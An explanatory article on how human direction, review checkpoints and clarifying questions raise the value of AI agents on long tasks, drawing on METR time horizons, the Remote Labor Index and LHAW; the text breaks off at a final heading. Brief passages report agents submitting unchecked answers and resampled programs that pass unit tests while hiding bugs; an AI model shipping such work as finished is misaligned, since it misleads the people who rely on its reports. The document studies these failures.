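# Human Judgment as a Complement to AI Agents on Long Tasks

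## What the argument says and which measurements it concerns

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. Researchers usually test agents in autonomous evaluations, where the agent receives written instructions and works alone until it submits something. A program or a panel of people then marks the result. But people who use agents at work often pick the task, look at what comes back, ask for changes and abandon some attempts. According to the complementarity argument, autonomous evaluations therefore understate what agents are worth to a person who works with them, above all on tasks that would take a skilled person many hours or days.

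Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a new training method makes a small language model better at arithmetic, a job that would take the researcher two days. Early on, the agent assumes that none of the questions in a test file appear in the training data, but half of them do. The main result is therefore wrong and the task scores zero, even though the code runs, the statistics are correct and the write-up is clear. A supervisor who knew the data would have caught the mistake in minutes, and the agent could then have rerun its code on a clean file.

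The argument generalizes from cases of this kind:

1. A long task needs more than execution. It needs direction (choosing the problem, specifying it, and choosing among approaches), error recovery (noticing that work has gone wrong, finding the cause and putting it right) and stopping judgment (deciding that work is finished, that an approach should be dropped, or that more effort is not worth its cost).
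2. Agents are weaker at direction, error recovery and stopping judgment than at execution.
3. A person can supply what the agent lacks in far less time than the whole task would take.
4. Therefore an agent's failures in autonomous evaluation understate its assisted value, which is what a person gains in time or quality by working with the agent instead of without it.

The claims about agents' weaknesses and the low cost of human help are empirical, and whether they hold can change with each new model. The claim about what long tasks need is closer to a description of work, although how much direction or repair a particular task needs is also an empirical question. The argument also assumes something not on the list, that a failed run contains something worth saving. If the agent in the example had designed the wrong experiment altogether, a correction at the end would have saved very little.

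### Who has made the argument

The argument has no standard statement, and its parts come from several groups. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conclusion above. It would keep standalone tests, but it argues that they measure something different from tests of teams and that the field often treats standalone performance as the only question. Its main concern is that benchmarks steer developers toward replacing people. It does not discuss at length the narrower question of how to interpret one agent's failure on one long task.

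The argument also does not imply that an agent with a better autonomous score is a better collaborator. *Kolab* (2026), a dataset of more than 115 hours of screen recordings in which 50 professionals work with agents, starts from the observation that strong results on automation benchmarks do not imply effective collaboration. Assisted value may be higher than an autonomous score suggests, but nobody can calculate it by adding a fixed bonus to that score.

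There is some direct evidence that agents lag in judgment. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published results on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their coding results kept improving. These results support the premise, but they cover only two tasks, one of them marked by a single organization's staff, so they don't show how wide the gap is.

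*LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, includes a small experiment on how much human help agents use. Agents could ask a person for help whenever they chose, and the person answered with next steps and explanations, not finished code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used help 2.4 times per task on average, or 2.1 times when it also started with a human-written plan. The help steered agents away from unproductive paths that a plan alone could not account for in advance. These counts don't measure the person's time, and a person may need to read for an hour before giving one sentence of useful advice.

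### How researchers measure a time horizon

The best-known measure of how well agents working alone handle long tasks is the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR study of 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, took people about a second. One eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors. The longest took around 30 hours.

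To time the tasks, the researchers recruited professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or an estimate if no attempt succeeded. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein said that the geometric mean keeps people who take much longer than others from dominating the figure. He said the measure uses length because models can answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet fail at mundane jobs with many steps. Timing people who already have the expertise reduces the effect of knowledge on the measure, so that it more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires.

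Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers converted every result to a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. With natural logarithms, the formula amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A technical note from METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate:

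horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which puts β close to 1. On that curve, it would have had about a 6% chance of completing a two-day task (16 working hours). That figure describes a model from early 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

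The hours in a time horizon express a task's difficulty as the time a person would need, so a horizon of 16 hours does not mean that an agent runs for 16 hours or that a person can safely leave it alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help with the mixed third. On the tasks where it always failed, something else had to change, and according to the complementarity argument, a person should be useful there.

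The procedure omits most of what that person would do. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that partial progress on the hardest tasks usually scored zero. METR (2026) adds, in a separate note on the measure's limits, that no task in the suite involves back-and-forth between an agent and a person. However, the agents receive considerable human help before they start. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria, so someone has already chosen and specified the problem. A horizon therefore reflects error recovery and stopping judgment much more than direction. An agent that had to find its own problem might do worse than its horizon suggests.

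Kwa and colleagues also sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, 16 came from abandoning the task too early or submitting an unchecked answer, 7 from faulty reasoning, 6 from poor planning or choice of tools, and 2 from repeating actions that had already failed. Repetition caused 12 of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model. The counts fit the premise that judgment fails more often than execution, at least for o1. The drop in repetition also shows how quickly one such weakness can fade, and both models are now far behind the best current ones.

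### The same model with a person present

Data from ordinary use give a rough idea of how much the person's presence could matter. The January Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) compared success rates with how long tasks would take a person, using a large sample of conversations, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In METR's tests, that model had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. The task length at which the success rate was 50% was about 3.5 hours in traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly from businesses, and about 19 hours in the Claude.ai chat application.

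Anthropic explains the gap between 2 hours and 19 hours partly by the complementarity argument: users can break a complex task into smaller steps, and their feedback lets the model correct course. Kulveit and colleagues likewise take the 19-hour figure as a tacit measurement of a human and an AI system together. But users also bring tasks that they expect to work, as Anthropic points out, whereas METR gives every model a fixed set. Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded and how long the work would have taken a person. Because task selection, grading and human help all differ, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from any one of them.

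### What the Remote Labor Index counts

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index, which grades commissioned work as pass or fail. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans, audio and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces a deliverable. Three human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

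When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some reports that month gave 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the share is probably higher today.

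The remaining 84% of projects all count the same, but they should not, because some submissions are more useful to a professional than others. One brief was to redesign an engagement ring around a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were too crude for professional work. A jeweler might well have used that file as a starting point. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A supervisor would gain nothing from that submission, and would have to open the 3D file to discover the problem.

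Scale Labs' analysis of failures by earlier agents shows the same mixture. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete deliverables in 35.7%, technical or file problems in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%, with some projects in more than one group. A person can quickly notice a missing file and ask for it, but can't fix amateurish drawing throughout a project as quickly. The index doesn't include the most important figure for the complementarity argument, which is how long a professional would need to bring each rejected deliverable up to standard.

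The rise to 15.8% also came partly from a change in how the agents worked. In the newer tests, a second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised until this critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results. So software can supply some error recovery and some judgment about when to stop, and an agent working alone may fail because it lacks a critic, which need not be a person. But software critics have limits. When the Center tried an automated judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%.

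Unlike on METR's software tasks, agents' success across the index stays flat or rises slightly as human completion time increases. Agents finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, and fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Outside software, then, a long task is not necessarily hard for an agent, so the case for human help has to rest on what a task demands and not on its duration alone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also warn that even a high score would not show that agents could take over a profession, because the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained.

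Graded scoring captures some of the useful progress a model makes before failing, which a pass-or-fail mark misses. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives credit for completed subtasks for this reason. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI scored models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and that the leading models earned 65% on average. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six met the standard for an employee. The same kind of work can therefore look like a clear failure or a two-thirds success. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model did 65% of the labor, since the missing third may contain the hardest part.

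### Uplift and two kinds of complementarity

To measure assisted value directly, researchers have to include the person in the test. *AI should not be an imitation game*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, defines output as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The person alone produces f(0, L), the AI system alone f(K, 0), and the two together f(K, L). Uplift, written as a ratio, is f(K, L) / f(0, L), or output with AI divided by output without it for the same human time. For speed, the ratio is time without AI divided by time with it.

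Team complementarity is a stricter condition. It holds when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the agent alone, so f(K, L) must exceed both f(K, 0) and f(0, L). Suppose a person alone earns 20 points on a task, the agent alone 50, and the pair 40. Uplift is 2 because working with the agent doubles the person's score, but there is no team complementarity because the agent scores higher alone.

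Two inputs are economic complements when more of one raises the marginal value of the other. In the notation above, this means an extra minute of human time adds more to output when K is larger. A team can outperform each of its members without meeting this condition. If a person and an agent label separate piles of photographs, they label more together than either would alone, but a faster agent doesn't make the person's next minute more valuable. If the person instead chooses which experiments the agent will run, a good choice is worth more when the agent can run ten in an afternoon rather than one.

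When the agent fails a task alone and failure scores zero, uplift above 1 is equivalent to team complementarity, because the team only has to beat the person working alone. The two are no longer equivalent once the agent can finish without help. Tests built to find complementarity can miss tasks the agent can finish alone. *CentaurEval* (2025), which included a controlled study of 45 people using AI coding tools, uses only tasks designed to require collaboration, so its results cannot show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

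Researchers cannot convert a time horizon directly into uplift either. METR explains that they would need to know how long a person spends writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing parts of the work by hand.

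## How checkpoints turn a failed long run into saved time

An agent that usually fails a long task alone can still save a person most of the work if the person checks its output along the way. At each checkpoint, the agent waits while the person accepts the latest piece of work or sends it back. The saving can be calculated from how often the agent fails, how long a review takes and how many bad pieces the person catches.

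### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of skilled-human work. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed time:

success = 2^(−T/h)

Here T is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 4 hours completes half of 4-hour tasks, a quarter of 8-hour tasks and 6.25% of 16-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right, with no chance to repair a mistake later.

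Ord drew the curve over METR's results for six agents. It fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he ran no formal comparison. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) later compared three shapes of decline across 36 pairings of a model with a kind of task. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28 pairings. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some task length and then failed abruptly.

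The model does less well on short tasks. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25. A later version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, k, which lets the failure rate change with length:

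success = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

When k is 1, the model is the same as the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every agent, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent with a four-hour horizon would complete 20% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 6% under the half-life model, but only 63% of two-hour tasks, compared with 71%.

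This does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same kind of curve. At long lengths, most successes come from the easier tasks, so the average success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would imply. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Even a failure rate that rises within each task could produce METR's curves.

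*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, that longer tasks are harder mainly because they are more likely to contain one very hard step. The chance of success is then h / (h + T), METR's logistic curve with β = 1. Ord replied that he saw his own model as a first approximation and expected something better to replace it.

### A 16-hour task in eight segments

An agent with a half-life of 4 hours, working alone, succeeds 6.25% of the time on a task that would take a person 16 hours. Suppose a person divides the task into eight two-hour segments and reviews each one before the agent starts the next. If a segment is bad, the agent does it again.

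Each attempt at a segment succeeds with probability p = 2^(−2/4), or 70.7%. A segment therefore needs 1/p = 1.41 attempts on average, and all eight need 11.3. If the person always recognizes a bad segment and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews take 113 minutes, or about 1.9 hours. The person spends 1.9 hours on the task instead of 16, which is about 8.5 times as fast. The agent does the equivalent of about 23 hours of human work because it repeats some segments.

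For N segments and a review cost of c, the person spends N × c / p. Working with the agent saves time only if this is less than T, which gives the break-even rule:

c < p × T / N

In the example, the limit is 0.707 × 120 minutes, or about 85 minutes. Checking a segment could take most of the time needed to do it by hand, and the person would still save a little time. The 85 minutes also has to cover writing instructions and waiting for the agent.

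The result depends little on which failure curve is right, as long as each segment behaves like a separate two-hour task. The person's time rises from 1.9 hours to 2.1 with k at 0.6, and to 2.0 with the hardest-step formula. The choice of curve matters much more when the agent works alone, where its success rate ranges from 6% to 20%.

The 10-minute review is the more doubtful number. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the time experts need to review outputs would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were good. At that ratio, a two-hour segment takes 33 minutes to review, and the person in the example spends 6.3 hours. The saving is still large, but the uplift drops from 8.5 to 2.5. The GDPval paper's own estimate of GPT-5's speedup is only 1.12 to 1.39 times when experts also redo the outputs that fail.

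The effort of review also depends on the kind of work, and it may change as agents improve. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using for jobs such as extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less work than producing, but not for judgments that take nearly as long to check as to make. METR expects that an agent which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention may take more labor.

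The best segment length depends on how long reviews take. If every review took 10 minutes regardless of length, the person would spend the least time, 76 minutes in total, with three segments of 5 hours 20 minutes each. Longer work usually takes longer to review, though, and if review time grows in proportion to length, shorter segments are better because less good work is thrown away with the bad. There is probably a lower limit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Cutting half-hour segments into five-minute ones may therefore add reviews without making each segment much more likely to succeed.

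### How much depends on catching errors

Reviewers miss some bad segments. Suppose the person accepts every good segment but catches only 80% of the bad ones. Of all attempts, 70.7% are then good and accepted, and 5.9% are bad but accepted. An accepted segment is therefore good 92.3% of the time, and all eight are good only 53% of the time. The table gives the results for other detection rates, all with 10-minute reviews.

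| Bad segments caught | Accepted segments that are sound | Whole task succeeds | Person's review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 6.25% | 80 minutes |
| 50% | 82.8% | 22% | 94 minutes |
| 80% | 92.3% | 53% | 104 minutes |
| 95% | 98.0% | 85% | 111 minutes |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 113 minutes |

If the person detects no errors, they approve everything and the task succeeds 6.25% of the time, the same as if it had never been split. In this model, splitting a task helps only if someone or something catches the bad segments. Extra checkpoints can't make up for poor detection. A person who catches 80% of errors would get at most 57% of tasks right even if they checked continuously, because a fifth of the errors would slip through.

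The last column also shows why review time is a poor measure of the benefit. The less a reviewer catches, the less time the reviews take, because the reviewer sends fewer segments back. If the reviewer who catches 80% discovers the failed tasks later and does them by hand, the average time rises from 1.7 hours to 9.3.

Catching more errors usually takes longer. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with time. On that assumption, if 10 minutes catches 80% of bad segments, catching 95% takes about 19 minutes. The person's total time rises from 1.7 hours to 3.4, and the task's success rate from 53% to 85%. For most work, the higher success rate would be worth the extra time.

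False alarms matter less. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula for how often an accepted piece of work is sound:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where a is the share of good work that the checker accepts and b is the share of bad work that it accepts. If the person in the 80% case also rejects a tenth of the good segments, the whole task succeeds 49% of the time instead of 53%, and the reviews take about 11 minutes more.

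Splitting a long task may by itself help real agents. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. In one experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 did when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a later experiment, giving the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task brought the error rate back to that of a short task. However, the new task started from a correct intermediate value, which someone would have to verify in practice.

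### The checker need not be a person

By this arithmetic, an automatic checker that caught the same share of bad segments would produce the same success rate without taking any of a person's time. Using a human reviewer therefore makes sense only if people catch errors that available software misses, or can tell the agent how to fix them.

Software checks are enough for some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, with no errors and no human checker. For each move, MAKER sampled answers from a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, in separate calls until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. A model that erred once in a thousand moves would have had almost no chance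 of solving the puzzle without an error in one run.

The same voting rule would help in the 16-hour example. If the attempts were independent and every bad attempt gave the same wrong answer, a three-vote lead would raise each segment's success rate from 70.7% to 93.4% and the whole task's to 58%, slightly better than with the person who catches 80% of errors. But voting requires a way to tell when two answers match, and two-hour pieces of work rarely match exactly. MAKER also had advantages that most long tasks lack. The researchers had defined the steps and put a winning strategy in every prompt, and the model's mistakes were nearly independent. When they ran it twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

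The independence of checks matters as much as their accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes a checker that most wrong answers fool more than half the time. Calling it repeatedly and taking the majority verdict lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 56% to 50% in the paper's example. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents in economic theory, similarly warns that an error goes through if the model that writes a proof and the model that checks it both accept the same false lemma.

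An automatic checker can also check too little. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When they gave the true rate, it let no wrong figures through.

### Where the assumptions fail

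Some tasks don't divide into parts that anyone can judge separately. If the person can review the 16-hour task only as a whole, the agent needs 16 complete runs on average to produce one good result, and the break-even limit falls to one hour per review, which is not long to check two days of work. But the parts can be large. With four 4-hour segments, the agent succeeds at each half the time, so the person makes eight reviews on average. Even at 20 minutes per review, the total is 2.7 hours.

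Other tasks can be divided into segments, but their errors show only at the end. For example, a wrong assumption about a file format may cause trouble only when the whole program runs. Suppose that after each failed final check, the person reviews the segments in order until they find the first bad one, and the agent redoes everything from there. The person spends at most 2.6 hours, not much more than before, but the agent's work doubles to the equivalent of 46 human hours. If the person can't recognize the bad segment even in hindsight, the agent has to start again from the beginning.

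Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled this sequence in *When Should Users Check?* to choose the best times to check. Their model places checkpoints further apart where the agent's steps are more reliable. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking at the chosen points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end. The gain was modest, although the tasks were much shorter than 16 hours and the researchers had set the errors in advance.

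Retries are less useful when the agent fails in the same way each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model in METR's data attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In the worst case, the agent always succeeds on 70.7% of segments and never succeeds on the rest. A person who does each failed segment by hand after one attempt then spends about 6 hours in total, including 4.7 hours on those segments. This total is three times the original estimate but still well under 16 hours. The hardest-step model leads to a similar conclusion, because dividing a task leaves its hardest step in one of the segments.

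A retry can also do harm. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a weak model that answered about 28% of 1,319 questions correctly. A detector flagged 473 wrong answers and 67 correct ones. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the correct ones, for a net gain of eight. Better detection would have helped, but the larger problem was that the model rarely answered correctly on the second attempt. The checkpoint model doesn't account for the possibility that a person who explains the mistake might do better than a bare retry.

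An agent retries its hardest segments most often, and each retry is another chance for a bad version to get past the checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this with programs checked by unit tests, which are small automatic tests of a program's parts. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, but on harder ones, further attempts were more likely to produce programs that passed the tests and still contained subtle bugs.

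Finally, all eight segments can pass their checks and the result will still be useless if the person has chosen the wrong problem or method. If there is a 20% chance of this, success can't exceed 80% even with perfect reviews, and for the person who catches 80% of bad segments, the chance of success falls from 53% to 42%. Checking the segments more often won't reduce this risk unless someone also reconsiders the plan.

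## Choosing what to do

Even perfect reviews can't rescue a misdirected project. Giving direction means choosing the question, filling in what the instructions leave out, and choosing an approach when nobody will know for days whether it works. A person may do this better than an agent because they have context, meaning facts about the situation that the agent has not seen. Or the person may have better judgment, meaning they would choose better than the agent given the same facts.

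Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to find a way to reduce missed appointments. The agent proposes a trial of text-message reminders, unaware that the hospital introduced them last year. The manager can correct this in one sentence. But if the agent knows about the reminders and proposes a study whose result would not change what the hospital does, the manager has to reject the plan and help choose another.

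Whether an agent lacks context or judgment affects how much human time a long task needs. A person can write context down once, and the agent can use it for the rest of the task. Judgment is harder to pass on, so the person has to make each choice or check the agent's.

### Choosing a question

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026 come close to testing this choice. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. However, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings can both be true if a design can pass METR's grading standard and still not be one that its staff would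 use. If so, models have improved a good deal in a year and are now close to producing designs that would help.

The evaluation task tests knowledge of context as well as judgment. A new evaluation's usefulness to METR depends partly on which ones it already has, what it can afford to run and which risks its staff worry about. A model without that information could propose a sound design that METR doesn't need. The philosophy task isolates judgment better because a reader needs little beyond the argument itself to score it.

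*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program, is a larger test of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because the researchers were confident and tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal they preferred in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human researchers would agree with the benchmark an estimated 77% of the time.

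The 17-point gap can widen over a long project, which may depend on several such choices. If a project depended on three independent ones, Fable 5 would get all three right 22% of the time and a human researcher 46%. This calculation treats the experts' preferences as correct. The benchmark can't measure which proposals would have led to better research, and experts disagree on about a quarter of the pairs even after the filtering.

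In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers tested the choice of question separately from the design of the study. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, with summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder as examples of good work. AI graders and doctoral candidates then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which.

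Graders preferred GPT-4's study design to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the frontier models OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 did better than Snyder on study design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, situations in which chance or an arbitrary rule treats otherwise similar people differently. But the models mostly lost to Snyder when graders judged which proposal would teach readers more about something important.

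The choice of papers may have biased both results. Hall and Myers used highly cited papers, whose questions are probably better than most, and many of those papers are decades old, so their methods may look dated. Still, the results suggest a sensible division of labor in which a person picks the question and the agent designs the study.

The human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better, which is a harder problem for that reading. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be a meaningful concept, or that people may value a question because a person came up with it. In either case, a person who chooses the question has chosen something they care about, but hasn't necessarily used better judgment than the agent. A more capable agent would still have to ask them what they care about.

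In AI research, where experiments give clearer answers, agents may already choose well. Hall and Myers cite an October 2026 analysis by P-Zero finding that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. This is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's 60% on *TASTE*, unless choosing experiments is much easier than ranking proposals that can be judged only by expert opinion.

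A person may not need to say much to change an agent's direction. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so the marks are only a rough guide. In development runs, the kind of research the agent produced varied with the one or two sentences that set the research area. If that holds more widely, a person who knows which area matters can redirect days of an agent's work in about a minute.

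### Filling in an incomplete specification

Even a well-chosen question usually comes with incomplete instructions, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. The missing information is mostly context, which they should be able to supply in a short answer if the agent notices the gap and asks.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much this matters by removing information from tasks that agents could otherwise do, or at least get halfway through. The team, at Scale AI, took tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real programs; and TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company. A language model picked out pieces of each task's instructions that belonged to one of four kinds:

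- **Goal:** what to produce and what counts as done. An agent told to write "the summary" may not know who will read it or how long it should be.
- **Constraint:** the rules and thresholds. "Top customers" could mean those who spend most or those who buy most often.
- **Input:** which data, file or system to use, as when someone asks for "the latest dataset" and there are several.
- **Context:** background that an insider would know, such as who belongs to "the team" that should receive a report.

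The researchers then deleted one or two pieces at a time and ran agents on the altered tasks. Some deletions made agents fail every time, some made the results vary, and some did no harm because agents could infer what was missing. The final set has 285 altered tasks of all three types. In half of the tests, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions and answered only questions about the deleted pieces.

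The table shows some of the results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and benchmark | Full instructions | Information missing | Information missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96% | 79% | 79% |
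| Claude Opus 4.5, TheAgentCompany | 62% | 32% | 39% |

Only the MCP-Atlas rows compare each altered task with its own original. On the other two benchmarks, several altered tasks can share an original, so GPT-5.2's 91% does not mean that it did better with worse instructions.

Opus 4.5 scored 53 points lower on MCP-Atlas when information was missing, and asking questions recovered 31 of those points. The user had the answers and was always available, so much of the remaining loss probably came from questions that the agent didn't ask or asked badly. The problem is clearest with Sonnet 4.5, which asked questions in only 11% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points. An agent needs some judgment to recognize that it lacks context, even when a person can easily supply it.

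Agents shouldn't ask about everything either, because each question interrupts someone. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas and gained less per question than any other model. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of 280 attempts in which GPT-5.2 had asked something.

Agents can ask fewer questions when a person is busy. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 attempts. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. The first 124 questions raised the average share of subgoals completed by 17 points, while the other 142 added only about 9 more.

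The kind of missing information also mattered. On MCP-Atlas, four of the five models gained less from asking when part of the goal was missing than when a constraint or an input was. For GPT-5.2, questions added 23 points when it lacked part of the goal, 45 when it lacked a constraint and 41 when it lacked an input. One possible reason is that failing to find a file is a clear sign that something is wrong, whereas an agent with an unclear goal can produce something plausible without detecting a problem. Consistent with this explanation, *LHAW* also found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to detect.

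Missing background mattered least. Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of the affected MCP-Atlas tasks without it, although there were few such tasks. An agent could often guess these details from the rest of the instructions, unlike the reminders in the hospital example.

The simulated user knew every answer, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. A real manager may not have decided who the summary is for, or may not know what they want until they see a draft. The models tested are also well behind the best current ones, which may be better at noticing gaps.

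Even so, early questions look like a good use of a person's time. In the 16-hour task from the checkpoint calculation, if the reviewer catches 80% of bad segments and there is a 20% chance that the whole task is misdirected, the chance of success is 42%. If five minutes of questions at the start halved the risk of misdirection, the chance of success would rise to 48%. Spreading the same five minutes over more than 11 reviews would add less than half a minute to each.

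### Choosing among approaches without quick feedback

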